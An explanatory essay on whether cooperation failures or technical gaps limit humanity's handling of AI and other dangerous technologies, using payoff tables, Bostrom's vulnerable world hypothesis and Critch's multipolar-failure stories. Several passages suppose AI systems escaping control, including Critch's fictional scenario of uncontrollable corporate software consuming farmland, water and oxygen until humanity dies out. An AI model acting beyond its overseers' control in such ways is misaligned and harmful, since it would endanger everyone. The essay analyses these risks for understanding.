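# Human cooperation as a limit on managing powerful technology, and whether better-intentioned leaders would remove it

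## What it means to say that cooperation is the limit

Many writers on powerful technologies, from nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence (AI), hold that failures to cooperate limit humanity's ability to manage them more than gaps in technical knowledge do. For example, two companies may each be about to finish a new AI system and want three more months to test it. If both waited, neither would fall behind and both systems would be safer. But each fears that the other will release early and take the market. So both release early, even though each would have preferred that both wait.

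People inside the leading AI companies describe their situation in nearly these terms. In July, 1,171 of their employees wrote in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Eleven weeks later, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that the result was a voluntary accord, but no new laws and no real enforcement.

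Such a case is called a collective action problem, in which each party, acting for its own reasons, helps bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies and point out that a price war is a collective action problem too. The companies suffer from it, but their customers do very well. So cooperation among the makers of a technology is good for everyone else only if the result they would reach together is too. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, has a complaint of this kind about one set of proposed AI rules. Ya Libnan reports that he calls them "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can afford them and startups cannot.

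### Telling the two limits apart

One way to tell whether cooperation or technical knowledge is the limit is to imagine each problem solved completely and ask what could still go wrong.

Even if every developer kept every promise, and everyone could see this, quite a lot could still go wrong. Askell and colleagues note that the safety of an AI system may be extremely hard to measure, even for people who understand the technical details, and that a company with too much confidence in its system may release something harmful. It could make that mistake even if it had no rivals. Developers who cooperated perfectly could agree on a safety test, all pass it, and all be wrong about whether their systems were safe. During the development of the atomic bomb, there was a serious fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Calculation showed that the chance was small, which no treaty could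 have established. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for slower progress so that risk prevention has time to keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* summarises him as saying that the extra time is worth having only if companies use it to strengthen their safeguards.

Even if every technical problem had a known, freely available solution, applying it would still take time and money, and a developer in a close race might skip it. The solutions would also leave open whom a system should obey, and a government could use a perfectly obedient system against its neighbours.

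Harm occurs in both halves of the test, so cooperation cannot be the only limit. A better argument for the claim is that people who cooperate perfectly but do not yet know how to make something safe can decline to build it until they do, while people who know everything about safety but cannot cooperate have no such fallback. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the cooperators realise what they do not know. If they are all falsely confident that they can make the thing safe, they will go ahead together.

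*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the distinction a mathematical form. Two profit-seeking firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot influence. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached. Once it goes above that level, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good, and the chance of disaster stays the same or rises as the gap widens. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither firm can gain by changing course alone. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint is not if the firms start equally advanced. At middling levels of danger, both racing and restraint are equilibria. When the danger is high, restraint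 is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In this model, faster safety research shrinks the range of conditions under which the firms race. But in the version where danger grows in proportion to the gap, some racing equilibria survive even when safety knowledge moves almost as fast as the firms can. The model rules out safety research that keeps up with developers at full speed. On those assumptions, better technical knowledge narrows the cooperation problem without removing it. The model also gives a reason for less pessimism, because firms that care only about profit will hold back if the disaster threatens their profits enough.

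The two limits also overlap. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to slow AI deliberately. Finding out what a rival is training in its data centre is partly an engineering problem, so some of the knowledge needed for cooperation is technical.

### Two games

Game theorists study such situations with small tables of payoffs, which are numbers showing how much each party likes an outcome. Each party chooses without knowing the other's choice. In the tables below, each developer either takes care, by testing longer, or races. The first number in each cell is the first developer's payoff.

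In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint care to a joint race:

| | Second is careful | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is careful, racing yields 5 and being careful yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and being careful yields 0. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

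In an **assurance game**, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers care if it trusts the other to be careful, and prefers to race if it does not:

| | Second is careful | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here racing against a careful rival brings 3, less than the 4 from joint care. Joint care is therefore an equilibrium, but unfortunately so is joint racing.

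Trust can make care the better choice in an assurance game, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues assume that a company will cooperate when the expected value of doing so exceeds that of defecting. Let *p* be the probability the first developer assigns to the second being careful. In the assurance game, care is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so care is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, so racing is better even if the first developer trusts the second completely. (The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs. If being careful alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the assurance game would drop to one third.) Repetition reduces the contrast between the games, because a developer that expects to meet its rival again has to consider its reputation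 and the risk of retaliation. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore come to resemble an assurance game.

The popular view is that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The article's reason is that AI may be safer if everyone slows down, while any laboratory that slows down alone risks defeat. But that is true in both tables, so it doesn't settle which one describes the race. That depends on what a laboratory would do if it were sure that the others would wait.

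*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, offers a way to work out when a developer does better to wait than to build. Let *d* be the chance that a new superhuman system escapes control and ruins everyone, *W* the value of winning the race, and *D* the size of the harm if things go wrong. A developer that builds while its rival waits can expect (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*. If neither builds, the payoff is zero. So if its rival waits, the developer does better to wait too whenever *d* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race is an assurance game once the chance of ruin passes 10 per cent. At ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about states that race towards superhuman AI, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes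 the view that racing is each side's best choice.

These results depend on how the people in charge see the payoffs. One reader of the blog post objected that, for an individual leader, winning could mean escaping death from old age. That would make *W* very large and raise the threshold.

It is also possible that the parties prefer to race. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Cooperation has not failed when both play unsafe, because there is no other joint result that both would prefer. The game becomes a dilemma only through the risk that unsafe play builds up over many rounds, once the maximum of that risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

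### Promises and checks

Two further obstacles can stop people who do want the same result.

One is a **commitment problem**: the inability to make a promise that others can rely on, because keeping it may later be against one's interest. A homeowner wants a new kitchen and a builder wants the work, but the builder asks for all the money in advance. Once he has it, a better job down the road may tempt him away. The homeowner knows this, so she does not pay and he does not start. He may be entirely sincere today. His trouble is that he cannot bind himself for next month. (Payment in stages is the usual cure, since it leaves him something to gain by carrying on.)

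The homeowner would at least notice if the builder failed to turn up. When people cannot notice a breach, they lack **verification**, a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. For example, two neighbours might agree to stop watering their lawns during a drought. Each would comply if sure that the other would, but either could run a sprinkler at two in the morning and leave little trace by breakfast. A water meter that both could read would let each check that the other was complying.

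In the assurance game, reliable verification may be enough, since neither side wants to race against a careful rival. The prisoner's dilemma also needs a penalty. If anyone who races loses 3 points, racing against a careful rival brings 2 points instead of 5, and a joint race brings −2 each. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does. But nobody can punish an undetected breach, so verification matters in both games.

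Cooperation on AI looks hard. Askell and colleagues warn that there may be no bright line between keeping and breaking an agreement to develop responsibly. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer a capability stays hidden, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) is consistent with this. In its simulated AI races, the best chances of a good outcome came from trust built over years, followed by treaties with rigorous verification. Such simulations are suggestive at most, because the players have no real company or country at stake.

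### What "better leaders" can mean

Replacing the people in charge with "better" ones could mean at least four things, and these conflict with one another.

A leader may care more about her own people, whether citizens, employees or shareholders. This can make a race worse, because if her people would suffer from a defeat, she has more reason not to risk losing by being careful. She may instead care more about everyone, including the rival's people, which changes the numbers in the tables. "Better-intentioned" properly covers only these two kinds of care, and it means little unless we specify whose welfare the leader cares more about.

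Having more accurate beliefs about risk is different from having better intentions. Suppose two leaders both think ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, but one puts the chance of ruin at 5 per cent and the other at 20. They see different expected payoffs, though neither need be kinder than the other. Askell and colleagues observe that some collective action problems rest on mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, and that correcting those beliefs can solve them. This doesn't require anyone's intentions to change. But more accurate beliefs can also undermine cooperation, since a leader who learns that the danger is smaller than she feared may start to race.

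Finally, a leader may share her predecessor's goals and beliefs but have more skill. She might run a safer laboratory or design an inspection scheme that the other side will accept.

Arguments about AI companies often mix these meanings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said of the company and its rival OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. His examples include how carefully developers train a model, which is largely a matter of skill, and whether they are willing to hold it back, which is closer to a motive.

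It also matters how many leaders change. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* relays the writer Scott Alexander's worry that if only the most careful companies slow down, the reckless ones will get there first. Suppose one leader is replaced by someone who will be careful no matter what, and the rival knows it. Under the payoffs in the tables, Alexander would be right in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rival races and gets 5 while the careful leader gets 0. In the assurance game, the rival does better by being careful too (4 against 3), so replacing one leader is enough.

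That result requires a leader who is careful and is seen to be careful, so it does not cover one who races in order to set a good example from the front. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy leads others to copy its racing along with its safety practices.

Replacing every leader at once may not be a complete cure. In the assurance game, two new leaders who both want both sides to be careful will still race if each thinks the other is less than 50% likely to be careful. Besides having good intentions, they need to know about each other's. The number of leaders to replace also grows as a technology spreads, which is one reason the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives such weight to the range of human motives in his "vulnerable world" argument.

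Three questions, then, for any case in which people tried to control a dangerous technology together.

1. **Did the leaders want the good result?** Speeches are weak evidence, since a leader who prefers the race has every reason to sound regretful about it. Costly acts are better. Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan, and that tells an observer more than a signature does.
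2. **What stood in the way?** It might have been ignorance of how to make the technology safe, a false belief about the danger, a promise that nobody could rely on, or a breach that nobody could have seen.
3. **What changed when the leaders changed?** A new leader seldom arrives alone. The economy, the rival and the state of knowledge may all have shifted in the same years, and the newcomer may differ from the predecessor in beliefs or skill more than in kindness. But if a leader who plainly cared more about everyone ran into the same obstacle and stopped at the same place, the old leader's motives were probably not what had been holding things up.

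## The argument that uncoordinated technology ends in disaster

The best-known argument that humanity's inventions will outrun its ability to cooperate comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful.

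Bostrom's example of that luck is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had instead allowed anyone to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he would have had to tell his colleagues why to persuade them not to publish. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. People would soon have begun destroying cities. In 1933, Szilard could not have known whether nuclear bombs would be easy or hard to make.

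The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the **semi-anarchic default condition**. This is a world with three features:

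- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing what almost everyone else strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. Countries have no reliable way to solve their shared problems, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- A wide range of human motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

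Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when people who value their privacy, or their country's independence, would have good reason to give some of it up.

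The definition of the semi-anarchic condition includes a range of motives, so a world of uniformly kind people would not meet it. The hypothesis therefore does not rule out that better people would solve the problem.

### Four kinds of black ball

Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability, "easy nukes", is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", are enough to devastate it. The danger depends on both ease and destructiveness. Most cities might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same five could spend that year making a germ that kills billions.

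In type 2a, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack, so neither could expect to win by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, each nuclear blast destroyed other nuclear weapons over a wider area, and nobody could detect a launch in time. Only the side that struck first would have survived, and fear alone could have started a war that both sides wanted to avoid. He also includes races to build superhuman AI in this type, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to someone who takes greater risks.

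In a type-2b disaster, a great many people each do a small part of the damage. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that the same greenhouse gases warm the Earth by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Only someone with very unusual values would blow up a city at great personal sacrifice, but a type-2 disaster does not require malice, because it can result from ordinary people driving cars or ordinary governments fearing attack.

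Better coordination would not prevent type 0, in which a technology carries a danger that nobody has noticed. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute to the explosion. The other kind, lithium-7, contributed even more, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. They could have made a similar mistake, and everyone would have died.

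Bostrom counts an accident as type 0 only if the people involved would have gone ahead even with good coordination, in the mistaken belief that the benefits outweighed the risks. Suppose the atomic bomb's makers had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to be sure. They would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany would not wait, and they might have gone ahead. A resulting accident would be type 2a. His clearer example of type 0 is a physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter, after careful analysis had put the chance at practically nothing.

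### Changing what people want

**Preference modification** is Bostrom's term for reducing danger by changing what actors want while leaving their number and powers roughly unchanged. Putting better-intentioned leaders in charge is a small-scale version of this. How much it would help depends on the kind of black ball.

Reducing the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would help very little against easy nukes. In the worst cases one willing person is enough, so the number would have to fall to zero. Bostrom suggests that halving it might cut type-1 risk, the risk from destructive technology that individuals or small groups can easily use, by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive a new weapon will be. If a weapon lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill is about equally likely to be a million,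 ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

Suppose that 1,000 people are willing to use such a weapon and that they all succeed. If each kills a million people, the death toll falls a little short of Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold. In the other four cases it is far above the threshold. If there were only 250 attackers, they could still kill 2.5 billion people at ten million each, so each of the five cases would have the same outcome as before. More generally, suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on upwards. If *N* people are willing to attack, halving *N* cuts the risk by a fraction log 2 / log *N*. That is 10 per cent when *N* is a thousand and 5 per cent when it is a million, which fits Bostrom's estimate.

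He allows one exception, when a new technology is at first so hard to use that only specialists in certain laboratories can manage it. Screening job applicants at those laboratories could then noticeably reduce the risk for a few years and give everyone else time to prepare.

Changing motives looks much more promising for preventing a first strike, because only a handful of states may have the weapons. Bostrom says the situation would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. This is a good comparison, but it involves more than kindness, because Finns and Swedes also know how the other side feels. If one superpower became as peaceable as Sweden and its rival did not believe it, the rival would have the same reason to strike first as before. Leaders would also have to care more about the other side's people, not just their own.

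For type 2b, Bostrom imagines something that almost anyone can do, that saves a fraction *X* of a person's yearly income, and that devastates civilisation if half of humanity does it. He guesses that half of humanity would do it even if *X* were less than 1 per cent. Suppose the threshold at which half would do it is 1 per cent, and a great moral improvement doubles it to 2 per cent. This saves civilisation only if *X* is between 1 and 2 per cent, because people would already have forgone a smaller gain and would still take a larger one. The guess of 1 per cent fits how little most people give to global charity, but Bostrom admits that people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good. If the threshold is really 5 per cent, doubling it protects civilisation over a wider range of *X*, from 5 to 10 per cent.

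Better intentions would do little about type 0, because they cannot correct a mistaken calculation. A leader who counted everyone's lives might insist on a smaller chance of disaster before going ahead, but even a malicious one has some reason to be careful. Bostrom mentions an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that this may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb.

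Bostrom concludes that preference modification could usefully supplement other measures but would give only very partial protection. However, his figures count only what kinder people would do directly. He concedes in a note that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might shift to a more cooperative equilibrium that would support stronger institutions. In an assurance game, where each side is careful if it trusts the other, a small change in what people expect of one another can lead both sides to be careful instead of racing. The 5 or 10 per cent could then be a small part of the total benefit of greater kindness.

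### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

If motives are unreliable, one alternative is to stop inventing things. Bostrom thinks this is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but this doesn't solve cases where protection remains much harder than destruction.

That leaves the other two features of the semi-anarchic condition. To stop easy nukes, a state would have to catch anyone who began to prepare an attack. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, and officers step in when software detects something suspicious in the recordings. He calculates that watching the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

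Such policing would not prevent a first strike, because the state itself would be the attacker. It might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very effective at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. For type 2a, Bostrom therefore wants global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

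He also doubts that the world can wait to act until it sees the danger. Countries can take decades to agree on a treaty, and by the time the last one is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. But a blogger could explain how to turn a biology paper published a week earlier into a weapon, leaving only days to respond.

Bostrom says very little about the drawbacks of these remedies and does not claim that they are worth it overall. He mentions that surveillance could help despots and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might stay in power permanently. Leaders' motives would therefore matter again once the remedies were in place, perhaps more than before, because no rival government could check a bad one. He also leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that the more likely the hypothesis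 is, the more reason there is to want stronger policing and global governance.

### How certain the disaster is

Jeffrey Ladish's 2020 essay, which uses the urn metaphor, makes the stronger claim that without coordination, future technology will cause human extinction. The economist Robin Hanson objected that "will" was far too strong. Ladish replied that he was assuming that if technology keeps improving, people will eventually discover some self-sustaining process that kills everyone, such as runaway AI or a synthetic organism. Hanson called this a strong assumption that did not fit past experience with technology. He said that species improve but do not tend to destroy themselves through a single improvement. Ladish agreed about technology but pointed to evolution, where new kinds of organism have replaced old ones.

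Hanson has the better of this exchange, but the historical record he appeals to is stronger evidence about some disasters than others. If an invention had killed 15 per cent of humanity, the survivors would know about it, so the lack of any such case is real evidence. But nobody would be here to observe a past human extinction, so the clean record is weaker evidence about extinction, which Ladish predicts, than about the lesser devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis. We can't infer much from it about either outcome when a technology is unlike any that people have used before.

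Another reader objected that research is much more targeted than drawing balls blindly from an urn. Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and strings between them, so that pulling one out drags others along. If people can recognise a black ball by touch before they pull it out, slowing research selectively makes sense, and the hypothesis is less troubling.

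Ladish is more cautious about cooperation. He regards it as necessary but not sufficient, since even if every country shared its intelligence and enforced the same laws, someone could still draw a black ball by accident. His essay also shows that some disasters can happen with little malice. He writes that the Soviet Union built a large biological weapons programme because its leaders feared that the Americans might have one. As far as anyone knows, the Americans had nothing comparable.

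People who share the same good intentions can still cause harm through the **unilateralist's curse**, the tendency for a harmful act to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. Ladish says that in the long run it will not be enough for 90 per cent of inventors to hold back. Suppose twenty laboratories could each release a dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all twenty hold back is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, which leaves an 88 per cent chance that at least one releases it. Better intentions would not change this figure, because the laboratories already want the same thing. They could greatly reduce the risk by agreeing to release the discovery only if most of them think it safe.

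### Traps that everyone hates

People also keep doing things that they can all see are harmful. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, calls such situations multipolar traps. When people compete for one thing, someone finds that they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who do the same prosper, while the rest drop out. Eventually everyone still competing has made the sacrifice, so nobody has an advantage and all are worse off.

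One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would make $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers install one, each makes $700. But a farmer who then disconnects his filter makes $999 while the others make $699, so soon the others disconnect theirs too.

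A common reply to Alexander is that people are not completely selfish, and that a little concern for others is enough to escape most traps. In the fish farm example, a farmer who disconnects his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $1 each, so he will leave it on only if he values their money at least 30 per cent as much as his own. A farmer who is 95 per cent selfish will disconnect it. A little kindness therefore doesn't keep the lake clean directly, though it may make farmers more willing to agree on rules and to shame those who break them.

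A better reply is that people usually meet again. Suppose two developers play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 points each for joint care, 1 each for a joint race, 5 for racing against a careful rival) over and over, and each is careful until the other races, and then races for good. Racing gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every round after that, so care pays as long as there is at least a 50 per cent chance of another round each time. Selfish people can cooperate on these terms. Manufacturers of cathode-ray tubes, faced with falling demand, formed a cartel instead of fighting to the finish. (Their customers may have preferred the fight.)

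People also talk to each other, which simple models leave out. In Alexander's most extreme example, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or complains. Everyone hates this but obeys for fear of the others. In real life, somebody would tell his family that the system was mad, they would refuse to kill him, and the idea would spread from friend to friend. Alexander accepts that most traps stop short of the worst outcome. For example, firms compete partly by giving customers what they want, and governments and social codes limit what competitors do to each other.

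So everyday life gives readers whom Alexander has left too pessimistic good reason for more hope. Unfortunately, that reason applies least to the dangers in Bostrom's typology. A successful first strike leaves no next round in which the victim can retaliate, and greenhouse gases come from billions of people who will never meet. During the Cold War, decades of repeated dealings between the superpowers went along with restraint in using nuclear weapons, but not in building them. Neither used them on the other, but together they built some 70,000 warheads, and Bostrom puts the cost of the world's nuclear arms at well over ten trillion dollars.

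### Processes that continue whoever takes part

The argument that most challenges the hope that better leaders would help comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same end whichever people carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and he catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still heads to the restaurant. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to keep one person away. Critch's collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting online as tkgilbert, explains that market roles, such as producer and consumer, account for such outcomes better than the particular firms do.

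Critch's main illustration is a story about companies that adopt software to do their managers' jobs. Companies that do not automate fall behind, while the automated ones trade more and more with each other, too fast for regulators to follow, until they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines do not. In one variant, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose their importance. Humanity dies out in every version. If one well-meaning chief executive refused to automate, her company would shrink and the others would carry on.

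These stories are fiction, and they all end alike because Critch wrote them that way. They illustrate this kind of process, but they are not evidence that competition is strong enough to drive one. Critch also thinks motives matter. He wants everyone involved to have strong preferences against human extinction and wants competition to be less fierce, and he calls both changes valuable and arguably necessary. His argument counts much more against replacing one or a few leaders than against changing what all of them want.

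The story also has a gap, because the disaster happens only if companies adopt software they cannot fully direct. A company whose software did what its shareholders wanted would be just as automated and would trade just as fast, but the shareholders would hardly want it to use up the oxygen. Perhaps companies would adopt the less controllable software anyway, since beating a rival requires software reliable enough to make money, which is a lower standard than keeping everyone alive. In that case, humanity would die out through a technical failure that competition had tempted companies to risk.

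### Whether coordination or technique comes first

Some people who work on AI safety think the technical problem comes first. Nobody yet knows how to make a system far more capable than people reliably pursue a chosen goal. Until somebody does, they argue, it hardly matters whether a wise council or a reckless company is in charge, because neither could give the system the goal it had chosen. To them, the rest looks manageable after that, since a team careful enough to solve the technical problem would probably be decent enough to let others help decide what to do with the result.

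The last step assumes, without proof, that ability and good intentions go together and that the people who build a technology get to decide how to use it. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who built the atomic bomb favoured international control of nuclear energy, but by then they had little say in the matter.

The opposite view is that countries that cooperated very well could wait. If so, either good coordination or good technique might be enough. But both are likely to be patchy in practice, and patchy cooperation may not last long without technical progress to support it.

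What people should work on depends on whether success requires both coordination and technique or only one of them. Suppose the chance of adequate coordination is 20 per cent, the chance of adequate technique is 50 per cent, and the two are independent. If both are necessary, the chance of success is 10 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to coordination raises it to 15 per cent, while adding ten to technique raises it only to 12. If either is enough, the chance of success is 60 per cent. Adding ten points to coordination raises it to 65 per cent, while adding ten to technique raises it to 68. So even people who agree on the probabilities should work on the weaker one if they think both are necessary, and on the stronger one if they think either is enough.

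But coordination and technical research affect each other. Developers who agree to wait gain time for research, and Bostrom points out that even a month's delay to a dangerous technology could matter if every month without a defence carries a serious risk. Research can also help cooperation by making it easier to take care and to detect cheating. But Bostrom thinks that stronger domestic surveillance, while it could make arms treaties easier to verify, could equally well make conflict between states worse.

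Someone with one year of work or one grant to give must choose between them, but humanity as a whole does not have to, because each can help the other.

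## What better motives change in a race

We can model a leader's good intentions by assuming that she adds *w* times her rival's payoff to her own. With *w* = 0 she cares only about her own side, and with *w* = 1 she counts both sides equally. We can then calculate how large *w* would have to be to end a race.

### How much concern is enough

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side got 3 from joint care and 1 from a joint race, while a side that raced against a careful rival got 5 and left the rival with 0. To a leader who gives the rival's payoff a weight of *w*, the outcomes are worth:

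| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is careful** | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| **Leader races** | 5 | 1 + *w* |

Care is the better choice against a racing rival once *w* is above 1/4, but against a careful rival only once *w* is above 2/3. So a leader who values the rival's points at a fifth of her own will race whatever the rival does, just like a leader who gives them no value. If *w* is above 2/3 for both leaders, both will be careful, whatever each expects of the other.

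When *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, each side wants to do the opposite of the other. If *w* = 1/2, a leader facing a racing rival values care at 2.5 and racing at 1.5, so she gives way. Against a careful rival, she values care at 4.5 and racing at 5, so she races. The two sides together get 5 points when one gives way, compared with 2 when both race, so this much concern does some good. But each leader would rather be the one who races, and they may not be able to agree on who that is. If they behave alike and cannot predict each other, then in equilibrium each is careful two-thirds of the time, and both race one time in nine. More trust can also lead a leader to race, because she does better by racing once she is more than two-thirds sure that her rival will be careful.

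A leader who alone has better motives gets 0 while her selfish rival gets 5. She may not regret this, because at *w* = 1 she values the result at 5 (0 + 5) and a joint race at only 2 (1 + 1). But her people now get 0, and they got 1 under her selfish predecessor, so they may prefer him.

Concern has more effect in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Leaders get 4 each if both are careful and 1 each if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 3 and the other gets 0. Leaders with *w* = 0 need to think the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to be careful before they will be careful themselves. For other values of *w* up to 1/2, the probability they need is (1 − 2*w*)/(2 + 2*w*). At *w* = 1/4, which changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, it falls to 20 per cent. From *w* = 1/2 upwards, leaders can be careful even if they are certain the rival will race.

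The weight can also be negative, if a leader counts the rival's gain as a loss. In the assurance game, a leader who subtracts more than a quarter of the rival's payoff from her own will race whatever the rival does. Two such leaders turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and successors who were indifferent to each other's payoffs would turn it back into an assurance game. This may be the most realistic improvement to hope for from better leaders, since they would only have to stop hating the other side.

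These thresholds depend on the exact numbers, and *Against racing to AGI* cautions against putting much weight on anything in such tables beyond the order of the payoffs. If racing against a careful rival brought 4 instead of 5, both thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma would be 1/3, with no middle range between them.

### Duties to one's own people

Most people think that a president or prime minister owes more to her own citizens than to foreigners, so a low *w* need not be a vice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a morality with special duties of this kind can defeat itself. Suppose each of two parents can either give their own child a small benefit or give the other's child a larger one. If both put their own child first, each child gets the small benefit instead of the larger one, even though neither parent was selfish and both did what the duty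 required. Parfit calls such a morality "directly collectively self-defeating" because the aims it gives people are achieved less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does.

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma can represent the welfare of two countries' people. Two leaders who are each devoted to their own people will both race, so both peoples get 1 instead of 3. Each leader would still race if she valued her own people's welfare ten times as highly, because racing would give her 50 instead of 30 if the other leader held back, and 10 instead of 0 if the other leader raced.

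Parfit's remedy is to revise the morality. In cases like this, people should do what would be better for everyone's children if all of them did it, provided they believe that enough others will do the same. The condition is sensible, because a parent who neglects her own child and gets nothing in return has helped only the other family. But it means a leader who accepts the revised morality still has to know what the other leader will do.

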